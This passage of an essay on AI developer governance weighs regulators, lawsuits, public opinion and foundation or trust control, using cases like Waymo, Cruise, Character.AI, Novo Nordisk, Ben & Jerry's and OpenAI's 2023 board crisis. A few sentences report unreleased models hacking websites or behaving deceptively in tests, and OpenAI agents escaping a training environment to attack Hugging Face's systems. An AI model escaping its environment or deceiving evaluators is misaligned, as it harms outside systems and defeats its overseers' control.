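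But founders usually have more say than other shareholders, as they do at SpaceX and Anthropic. A pension fund invested in either company can sell its shares or complain.

### Regulators and public opinion

Americans are uneasy about AI, which gives politicians a reason to act. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64% of US adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, and that 8% think AI is developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, cited by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These results suggest that politicians can be strict with AI companies at little risk of losing voters in either party, but they don't show that people will stop using a company's products or choose a candidate over the issue.

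In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic after several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

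The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. This largely fits the argument, since a safety incident became a financial risk that the company had to disclose to the people buying its stock.

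The same episode shows two limits. The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so a company that is honest about a dangerous product may have less to fear from it than one that oversells a fairly safe product. Anthropic also warned investors that it would probably keep receiving disproportionate government scrutiny. If officials choose targets partly for political reasons, a company can reduce its risk by improving its relations with them, without changing its models.

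California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not retaliate against staff who raise serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

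SB 53's main effect is to make a developer's safety promises legally enforceable. Before it, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had misled people. Now the attorney general can sue it for failing to follow its framework or for making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But the company writes the framework, and it can weaken a commitment as long as it publishes the change and gives its reasons. A $1 million fine is also small for companies of this size, at one two-thousandth of the price of the safeguards in the example above. The publicity and investigations that a violation would bring are probably a stronger deterrent.

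### Three companies without a mission lock

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, may be the best evidence for the argument. Like Google DeepMind, it belongs to Alphabet, and no foundation or trust oversees its mission. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by car insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four American cities from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers did, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

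Waymo has also paid for safety. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it describes safety as the reason for each of its main engineering choices and insists on several kinds of sensor where others have argued that cameras are enough. Any company would claim to care about safety, but the extra sensors are expensive, and the crash record suggests that the spending helped.

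The comparison with human drivers doesn't show how Waymo would have behaved under a charity's control. It might have been safer still, or it might have raised less money and put fewer cars on the road. Outside pressure should also work best for driverless taxis, because people see a crash at once and know whose car it was, and the damages are tiny compared with Alphabet's value.

Even so, pressure was needed in 2026. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May after its cars had driven into construction zones, and its June recall report described more than a dozen such cases. It gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its corrections had not solved the problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol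 cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway service an imminent hazard to public safety and barred it on 11 November. According to Waymo, the regulator acted before anyone had been hurt. Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where the California agency has no authority. It has no one appointed to guard a safety mission, yet it gave up more business than the order required. It may have expected other states to follow, or feared that an accident in Phoenix would hurt its case in California. Either motive fits the argument that public pressure and long-term risk keep safety on a company's agenda, whether or not the company is public-spirited.

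Cruise, a competitor that General Motors controlled, fared much worse. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed at the time. The company took its cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. A year later Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, and blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding.

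Cruise and Waymo operated in the same city under the same regulator, and both belonged to large for-profit corporations, so legal form can't explain why one did so much better. Cruise's managers had an enormous amount to lose, yet they still misled investigators. Outside pressure removed Cruise from the market and left Waymo, the more careful company. An industry can improve that way as long as its accidents are small enough to learn from, but if the first serious accident is a catastrophe, removing the company responsible comes too late.

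Lawsuits can be slow to change a company's behavior, as they were at Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots modeled on fictional characters and celebrities. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families followed. According to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), the company then added messages that direct users to mental health resources. In late 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, it also stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its bots, even though the service was popular with teenagers. In early 2026 it agreed to settle five cases.

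Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Its operational problems included spending $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. These figures come from the chief executive's court declaration, as reported by 404 Media and repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company would probably have been in trouble even without lawsuits, so its collapse is weak evidence that courts ruin careless developers.

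Character.AI's failure is better evidence for Shavell's point. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, but by the time it filed for bankruptcy, its assets were between $50 million and $100 million. Anyone with a claim against it now has to share that money with its other creditors. Both founders had already returned to Google and were no longer running the company when it failed. A developer losing $8 million or $9 million a month also has little reason to spend money on preventing a lawsuit that might arrive in three years, when the company may no longer exist.

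### Where the pressure falls short

Public pressure follows harm that people can see. After the IIHS study appeared in July 2026, Jonathan Adkins, the head of GHSA, an association of state road-safety offices, warned against judging driverless cars by "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complained that people expect such cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause. Four months later, a clip of the Waymo car and the highway patrol spread widely. The regulator had better grounds than the clip, since the cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. But Adkins's complaint has a more worrying counterpart in AI. If people focus too much on dramatic mistakes, they will give too little attention to dangers that have produced no footage.

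OpenAI's record in 2026 fits this pattern. In July the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that OpenAI disclosed several other incidents only after this one became public. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and the FTC's demands followed. OpenAI also paused some training and shelved a planned model that year, though the timing alone can't show how much outside pressure influenced these decisions.

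Outsiders can also reward a company for merely appearing safe. If customers can't tell $2 billion of safeguards from a well-written report that cost $5 million, a company that wants only their trust will buy the report. Safety is hard to compare even for driverless cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that companies must report their driverless crashes but not the miles they drive, and that only Waymo volunteers its mileage. The institute counted 50 serious crashes involving Cruise's cars but couldn't calculate a rate, so a passenger in 2023 had no good way to learn which service was safer. An AI model is harder to judge than a car because people don't agree on what counts as a failure or how to measure use.

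Companies can also respond to pressure by trying to change the rules. If spending $100 million on politics has a one in ten chance of defeating a rule that would cost a company $2 billion, it saves the company $200 million on average, twice what it spent. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic has lobbied in the other direction and endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

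An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire independent auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 passed a year later without either requirement. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking for shutdown controls and independent audits under SB 53. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the company's own reforms were still voluntary.

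## The argument that a controlling foundation can hold a mission

Outside pressure does little about dangers that nobody has seen yet, so an AI developer's caution depends largely on whether a controlling body can insist on it by itself. The best evidence that such a body can last comes from northern Europe. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled its brewery since 1882. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that foundations controlled a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies and 70% of its stock market by value. These companies compete in ordinary markets, and some have thousands of other shareholders, but nobody can buy them without the foundation's consent.

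Economists usually expect managers to serve themselves if shareholders can't discipline them. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* argues that a clear purpose can partly replace this discipline, because it gives managers a direction and makes employees want the organization to succeed. This argument is more plausible for employees who earn only a salary than for AI engineers whose shares may be worth millions.

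### How a foundation-owned company works

A founder near the end of a career typically gives the controlling shares to a new foundation, and Danish law makes the gift irrevocable. The founder picks the first board. After that, the directors usually choose their own successors, although a charter can reserve seats for the family or let an outside body appoint directors. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences, for example, appoints the entire board of the Carlsberg Foundation.

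Danish law requires at least a third of a foundation's board to be independent of the founder and their family, according to Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*. Germany has no such rule, and a German founder may be the board's only member. Danish employees may elect a third of the foundation's directors, but they did so at only about a fifth of the foundations that Hansmann and Thomsen studied.

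Those directors earned about $13,000 a year on average, a third of what directors of listed companies received, and they got no shares or options. Their average age was 64, and few can have been hoping for a better job later. They had almost nothing to gain personally from a higher share price, and no shareholder could remove them.

Many foundations keep control with a minority of the capital. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes, because its special shares carry ten times as many votes as the shares traded on the stock exchange. The company can therefore sell ordinary shares to investors without putting the foundation's control at risk. The German engineering company Bosch gives the votes and the profits to two separate bodies, and the American clothing company Patagonia has had a similar arrangement since 2022.

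| Company | Who has the votes | Who receives the profits |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation, about 77% | The foundation and public stockholders |
| Hershey | The Milton Hershey School's trust, about 80% | The trust and public stockholders |
| Bosch | An industrial trust, 93%; the founder's family, 7% | Mostly a charitable foundation, which owns about 94% |
| Patagonia | A purpose trust, all | An environmental nonprofit |
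| Mozilla | Mozilla Foundation, all | Mozilla Foundation |

This arrangement deals with the takeover problem that Hart and Zingales described, in which small shareholders sell to a bidder who would remove a safeguard they would all vote to keep. A foundation with most of the votes knows that its choice decides whether the bid succeeds. If it values the safeguard more than the gain from selling, it will turn the bid down.

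A controlling foundation's charter states its purpose and often requires it to keep a majority of the company's votes. The Hempel Foundation, which owns a Danish paint company, has a typical charter. The foundation's first purpose is to secure the company's future on a sound business footing, and its second is to give some of the profits to good causes. A foundation like this protects the business, which is a different task from making the business give up money for the public's sake.

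Foundations can change even these charters when their companies need capital. The Carlsberg Foundation had to own at least 51% of the brewery's capital until 2007, when it changed its charter to require only 25% of the capital and a majority of the votes. Carlsberg could then issue more shares to pay for acquisitions, which reduced the foundation's share of the profits but left it in control.

A national agency supervises the foundations in Denmark, and regional authorities do so in Germany. The Danish agency can enforce the law and the charter but can't overrule business decisions, and it may replace directors only for gross violations. It does sometimes intervene over money. Eldar and Ørberg describe a foundation whose company paid out only 6% of its surplus, half of which went to the foundation's stated purposes. The foundation pointed to the company's investments and direct donations,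 but the regulators rejected this defense.

### What researchers have measured

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. It estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned companies survive past the age of 40, against 10% of the rest. The comparison overstates the benefit of foundation ownership, because founders usually give away companies that have already done well for decades, and businesses that fail early never become foundation-owned.

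A fairer comparison starts at age 30, when many of the weak companies have already gone. About 70 of every 100 foundation-owned companies that reach 30 survive to 60, compared with about 20 of every 100 other companies. The researchers counted a merger or takeover as the end of a company, so part of the gap is probably because foundations refuse to sell. That makes the result more useful here, since a takeover can end a mission too. However, once the researchers allowed for size and profitability, foundation-owned companies were no less likely than family-owned ones to close or be taken over in a given year, so having a committed owner of any kind may matter more than having a foundation.

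Thomsen and colleagues also looked for signs that foundation-owned companies plan for the long term. These companies financed 52% of their assets with their own capital, compared with 42% at other companies, and so depended less on lenders. They also changed managers less often, after adjusting for the number of managers. They averaged 0.48, compared with 0.46 at other companies, on an index from 0 to 1 that combined nine accounting measures, such as the length of a company's debts and changes in its workforce. The difference is statistically significant but very small.

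Low debt should make a company harder to pressure, but foundation ownership may also depend on it. Thomsen and colleagues think this form of ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their growth from their own cash flow. A brewery or an established drug maker can do that, but the leading AI developers have had to raise tens of billions of dollars from outsiders.

Foundation ownership doesn't seem to reduce profits much. Studies summarized by Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as others, with steadier earnings. This comparison may overstate how well foundation-owned companies do, because foreign buyers often take over the most profitable of the other companies, which then leave the Danish stock exchange and drop out of the data. Larger foundation-owned companies also did better than their peers, while smaller ones did worse.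 *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* found that foundation-owned firms had somewhat weaker financial results than similar family firms.

Hansmann and Thomsen suspected that some foundations did better than others because they were more distant from the company's managers. They studied 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. Companies earned 6.4% on their assets before interest and tax when no more than two of their board members also sat on the foundation's board, compared with 3.8% when three or more did.

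Returns were highest when some of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board. That usually meant one or two people. This is probably because a foundation board with no shared directors knows too little about the business, while a board made up entirely of them has to judge its own decisions. The two boards overlapped completely at 39% of the companies.

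The researchers don't claim that separate boards caused the whole difference, since profitable companies can more easily afford a separate board and office for the foundation. To test whether profits explained the structure, they scored each foundation on six features, including board separation, its own premises and the presence of other shareholders. High scores in 1998 went with higher profits from 2003 to 2008, but high profits in 1998 didn't go with high scores later, which suggests that the structure affects profits. With all six features in one analysis, the effect of board separation alone was no longer statistically significant, so it may matter mainly as part of a wider practice of keeping the foundation at a distance from the company.

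These studies measured company survival, profits, debts and board seats, but not safety. None recorded accidents or whether directors had turned down a profitable product because it was dangerous, so a company could do well on every measure and still harm its customers.

The closest evidence on whether a controlling foundation keeps a company from taking dangerous risks comes from Danish savings banks, and it is discouraging. From 1988, Danish law let these banks become companies controlled by foundations. Only 6 of the 17 that converted survived to 2009. Although no investors could dismiss the foundations, some of the banks took excessive risks and failed in the financial crisis as a result. Critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor monitoring. The law had required most of a foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board as well, and parliament dropped that rule in 2011.

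### Five companies under pressure

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has used its control both to resist the market and to respond to it. In the 1990s and 2000s, many drug companies were merging, and Novo Nordisk was losing ground in diabetes treatment. According to Eldar and Ørberg, the foundation refused to give up control unless a sale would clearly leave it much better off. The company kept working on GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, a risky project, after competitors including Roche and Eli Lilly had abandoned similar ones. The drugs eventually made Novo Nordisk Europe's largest pharmaceutical company.

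By 2025 the company had lost its lead in obesity drugs to Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its peak. In May it announced that its chief executive would leave, and his successor took over in August. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors said they would leave because they disagreed with the foundation about how much of the board to change. They had proposed adding a few people with new skills, while the foundation wanted a much larger change. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, complained that the board had been too slow to recognize changes in the American market. Shareholders elected a new board in November, with Sørensen as its chair.

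The dispute was commercial and wasn't about drug safety or the foundation's research grants. The foundation still acted within its charter, whose first objective is to provide a stable basis for Novo Nordisk's business and research. The episode leaves little doubt that a foundation can remove a board within weeks, but it doesn't show whether this foundation would do so to stop a profitable but harmful product.

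The trustees of the charitable trust that controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker, themselves tried to sell the company. The trust uses its share of the profits to support a school for children from poor families. In July 2002 the trustees announced that they would look for a buyer, because too much of the school's money depended on one company. The share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, argued that a sale would hurt the town of Hershey, where many people worked for the company. He won a temporary injunction in September, and the trustees dropped the sale.

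The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that this estimate is based on a few days of trading, and that Hershey's shares beat both the industry and the wider market over the surrounding four years. Whoever is right, the trustees had a reasonable argument that selling would serve the school, while Fisher was defending the town. His intervention is good evidence that a public authority can stop guardians from selling a company, but the authority may be pursuing its own mission rather than the foundation's.

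Bosch and Patagonia don't have to satisfy outside investors, but Bosch still announced in September 2025 that it would cut about 13,000 jobs because its car-parts business was too expensive to run. Competitors and customers can pressure a company even when no shareholder is asking for more profit. Patagonia's founding family gave the business, worth about $3 billion, to a trust and a nonprofit so that its profits would go to environmental causes. The family still helps guide all three organizations, so nobody yet knows how the trust will act without them.

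Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, has no outside shareholders either, but it depends on a competitor for most of its revenue. Google, whose Chrome browser is far more popular, pays Mozilla to be the default search engine in Firefox. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in May 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of the company's revenue and that about 85% of this came from Google. Google therefore supplied roughly three-quarters of the company's revenue.

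Muhlheim was speaking in the US government's case against Google's search monopoly, where he warned that a ban on such payments could put Firefox out of business. An organization founded to keep the internet open was defending payments that helped Google stay dominant in search. Despite this dependence, Mozilla hasn't obeyed Google in everything. Since 2019 Firefox has blocked many of the cookies that advertisers use to track people across the web, although Google makes most of its money from advertising. Google kept paying, which suggests that the blocking cost it less than losing Firefox's users would have.

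### Whether any of them gave up profit for the mission

Fried and Reiter argue that other companies controlled by foundations or trusts should not reassure anyone about AI developers. At Hershey and Novo Nordisk, the controlling body needs the company's profits to pay for its good works, so it wants much the same thing as the other shareholders. Bosch, Patagonia and Mozilla have missions but no investors to oppose them. By Fried and Reiter's count, only three companies have ever had both a mission sharply opposed to investors' interests and guardians of that mission who can overrule the investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where the arrangement ended in open conflict.

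Eldar and Ørberg make a similar distinction. In an "income-generating" company, the foundation does good with the money the business earns. In a "socially oriented" one, the business itself is supposed to do good, and the foundation is meant to make sure it does. They place Novo Nordisk in the first group and OpenAI, as it was before its 2025 restructuring, in the second. Patagonia belongs to both, because its profits go to environmental causes and its trust is also meant to keep its manufacturing sustainable.

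The five cases mostly support the objection. Novo Nordisk's foundation may have given up a quick gain when it refused to merge, but it was hoping for larger profits later, and in 2025 it changed the board to improve the company's results. Hershey's shareholders did lose money, at least for a time, but a state official imposed that loss against the guardians' wishes. Patagonia's family made a very large sacrifice, but they were giving away their own property and didn't have to overrule an investor. Mozilla risked its largest source of income by blocking advertisers' cookies. This is probably the closest of the five to guardians putting a mission ahead of money, though withholding a product worth billions would be a much larger step.

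But the count of three looks too low, because Eldar and Ørberg describe several smaller companies with both outside investors and mission guardians. At Cafédirect, a British company that sells fair-trade coffee and tea, a nonprofit holds a special share that lets it veto changes that would threaten the company's ethical buying. Investors in Triodos, a Dutch bank that lends to environmental and social projects, receive certificates while a foundation holds the votes. Commercial banks own shares in Better Society Capital, a British social investment company, but none can have more than 5% of the votes, and a nonprofit has 80%.

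Buying coffee from poor farmers at a fair price costs more than buying it wherever it is cheapest, so the mission and the profits conflict. These companies show that some investors will accept such a conflict if they know about it when they invest. People who put money into an ethical bank presumably expect a modest return, while investors who valued OpenAI at $500 billion expected much more and have more to lose if the guardians say no.

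Eldar and Ørberg think the 2025 restructuring moved OpenAI toward the income-generating type, because the nonprofit now owns 26% of the business and plans to spend the proceeds on causes such as curing diseases. If they are right, the Danish record is now a better guide to whether OpenAI's foundation will keep its control, but a worse one to whether it will use that control to slow the company down, since the Danish foundations seldom had a reason to do this with their own companies.

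### Conditions that seem to matter

A foundation's board should be mostly separate from the company's. People who approved a product as directors of the company are badly placed to stop it as directors of the foundation. The Danish figures suggest that one or two shared members are enough to keep the foundation informed. Novo Nordisk has moved away from this separation, since Sørensen now chairs both boards, and OpenAI's two boards overlap almost completely. Eldar and Ørberg add that directors most need to be independent of the company's outside investors, and that independence from founders and donors who hold no stake in the business matters much less.

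The foundation also needs money that doesn't depend on the company's next decision. In 2024 the Novo Nordisk Foundation received about $0.8 billion from its investments and awarded about $1.2 billion in grants, so it can evidently spend more than it takes in for a while. A foundation with $5 billion invested elsewhere at 4% would have $200 million a year for staff and outside experts even if its company paid no dividend. If nearly all its wealth is in the company's shares, a costly delay hurts the foundation too. Britain's Wellcome Trust escaped that risk by selling its last shares in the drug maker Wellcome in 1995 and spreading its investments, which secured its medical charity but left it without a company to control.

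However, the foundation's own money can't replace the investors' money. Even $5 billion would cover only a small part of what a leading AI developer spends on computing. Mozilla's foundation owns the whole company and still can't easily do without Google's payments.

Someone outside the foundation has to be able to enforce its mission, because directors who choose their own successors otherwise answer to nobody. Denmark's agency has this power and applies a limited set of rules. Pennsylvania's attorney general had it too, but he was also running for office. Neither one judged whether a product was safe, and Danish law would not let the agency overrule a business decision on safety grounds.

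A mission is easiest to enforce when it is specific. Danish regulators can check whether a foundation still has its majority and how much of the company's surplus it has paid out, but nobody can check in the same way whether a company is developing AI for the benefit of humanity. Eldar and Ørberg suggest that an outside body could certify a business that lends to poor communities or employs people who struggle to find work, because it can see whom the business serves. They think certification is much less practical for the responsible use of AI. A charter could make some of the checking easier by requiring observable steps, such as an independent test before each major release and a published reason whenever the company goes ahead despite a bad result.

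## The argument that mission guardians backfire: Ben and Jerry's, and OpenAI's board in 2023

Denmark's foundations have controlled companies for generations but have seldom had to oppose investors over a mission. Critics usually expect guardians in that position to give in. In a May 2026 paper, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard argue that guardians who answer to nobody may do too much as well as too little. Such guardians may both hurt investors and bring about what they wanted to prevent, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

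Fried and Reiter argue that installing such guardians rests on three beliefs: that a company should work partly for society's benefit, that directors chosen by investors can't be trusted to make it do so, and that people whom investors can't dismiss can represent society effectively. They mainly attack the last belief, describing guardians as "agents without principals". Nobody can vote out a guardian who misjudges society's interests, as shareholders can an ordinary director who misjudges theirs. A goal like benefiting humanity is also too vague for anyone to prove a guardian wrong.

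Fried and Reiter count only three companies, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, as having mission guardians in sharp conflict with investors. Only Anthropic lets a large enough majority of stockholders remove the guardians. Investors in Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had no power to do so, and both companies went through a public crisis in which the guardians lost.

### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

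Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice-cream company Ben and Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for its progressive politics as well as its flavors. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. Unilever, a consumer-goods group many times its size, bought it in 2000. To complete the deal, Unilever signed a contract giving up some control over the subsidiary.

Unilever could appoint the chief executive and kept responsibility for finances and operations, along with every power the contract didn't expressly give to the board. Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats, and the nine independent directors elected their own successors. Only a majority of those nine could have one of them removed.

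The board was responsible for the company's social mission, its charitable giving and what the contract called the "Essential Integrity of the Brand". It could stop the chief executive from licensing the Ben & Jerry's name in a way that most directors reasonably considered inconsistent with that integrity. The contract listed 11 social priorities, including sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone given to dairy cows. The mission could change, but only in ways consistent with its history. The company's charter described the mission as progressive and "nonpartisan".

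This division left unclear who would decide whether to renew a foreign licence, because the decision involved both the brand, which was the board's responsibility, and operations, which were Unilever's.

For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private, although the directors sometimes considered suing. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever kept the factory open. If that account is right, the guardians overruled the owner on a financial decision. Fried and Reiter report the episode but give it little weight compared with what came later.

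### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to stop those sales. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a nonprofit in California, became the board's chair in 2018. In 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. The territories were soon removed from Zinger's licence, but he kept selling there because Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers based on location.

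On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The board had wanted a statement that did not mention future sales in Israel. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that the company would stay in the country "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC News that this was not its position.

The result was the opposite of what the board wanted. Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to end, had sued Unilever. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him ownership of the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand and everything else he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked.

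The board sued Unilever within days. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and the parties later set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. By November 2024, they were back in court over whether Unilever had kept its promises.

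Unilever had by then decided to separate its ice-cream brands, and in December 2025 it completed their spin-off as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum limited the independent directors to nine years on the board, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two seats that the parent company fills. The former directors are challenging the changes in court, so it is still unsettled whether an owner could lawfully remove these supposedly irremovable directors.

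### What the dispute cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter say that a sharp fall in Unilever's share price around the time of the announcement wiped out almost $10 billion of stockholders' wealth. That was roughly 6% of the company's value of about $150 billion. But Unilever also published disappointing results that week, and the news story they cite for the fall attributed it to rising commodity prices. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. That figure is less useful because more unrelated events can affect the price over a longer period.

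Fried and Reiter don't compare Unilever's shares with those of similar companies, ideally in the few days between the announcement and the results, as they would need to do to show how much of this came from the boycott. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022. The headline they cite links his departure to a "debacle" involving the drug maker GSK and to the arrival of the activist investor Nelson Peltz. Peltz had urged Jope to end the boycott, so the dispute may have contributed, but Peltz usually targets companies that perform badly.

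State pension funds did react to the boycott. At least six states decided to sell their Unilever securities, including New York, whose fund held $111 million of Unilever shares. Gioino puts the total at almost $1 billion. Other investors bought whatever the funds sold, so Unilever itself did not lose that amount. Its shareholders lose money only if such sales push the share price down, and $1 billion was less than 1% of Unilever's value.

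The costs that certainly came from the dispute are much smaller. Unilever promised at least $25 million in the settlement, paid for several years of litigation and gave up a business in Israel. Its managers also spent a great deal of time on a small subsidiary. The guardians did harm investors, but the claim that they cost investors billions is an inference from a fall in the share price that other factors could explain.

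The other half of the double trouble also needs some qualification, because the directors ended up only a little further from their goal than before. If they had done nothing, Zinger would have gone on selling ice cream in the territories under his licence. After their campaign, he could sell it there without a licence, and Palestinian farmers had been promised $20 million.

They failed partly because Unilever had, or at least took, the power to hand over the Israeli business despite their objections. Guardians who could veto the transfer might have achieved what they wanted, but at a higher cost to Unilever's shareholders. Fried and Reiter complain both that guardians' decisions get reversed and that guardians harm investors. Giving guardians more power would make reversals less likely, while giving them less would reduce the harm to investors.

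### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit directors had far more legal power than Ben & Jerry's board. They controlled the whole business and could fire its chief executive. The six directors in November 2023 were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

On 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman in a video call and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. In its public statement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business and supplied its computing power, found out only minutes in advance.

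Murati soon began trying to bring Altman back. On 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues to lead a new research team, and assured OpenAI's other employees that it would have jobs for them too. By the end of the next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned.

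Many employees had a lot of money at stake because they had been expecting to sell some of their shares to outside investors. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, investors began pulling out of these sales after the firing and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. The sale did go through in February 2024, at nearly three times the price of a year earlier, so shares worth $1 million at the old price could be sold for about $2.8 million.

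But the letter doesn't reliably show how many people cared mainly about money, or even how many wanted Altman back. An engineer who thought the board was right would still have had little reason to stay once she expected nine in ten of her colleagues to leave, because she couldn't have trained a large model with the few who remained. After enough people had signed, the safest choice for almost everyone else was to sign too, and Microsoft's offer meant they risked very little by doing so.

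At a meeting with the board, OpenAI's executives said that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would go against its mission. Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, according to Sutskever's October 2025 testimony in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was "definitely" not one of them.

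Toner had a point in principle, because a charity devoted to safe AI might reasonably prefer no company to a dangerous one, but Microsoft's offer had removed that option. If OpenAI had collapsed, Altman and most of his staff would have continued their work at Microsoft, a much larger for-profit company, without a nonprofit board to guard the mission.

The board gave in on 22 November. Altman became chief executive again, and D'Angelo was the only director who kept his seat. Two new directors joined him, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman returned to the board in March 2024.

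### What the people involved said under oath

Many of those involved testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which a jury decided against Musk in May 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that the board fired Altman over "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than any single event. McCauley said that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the business, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

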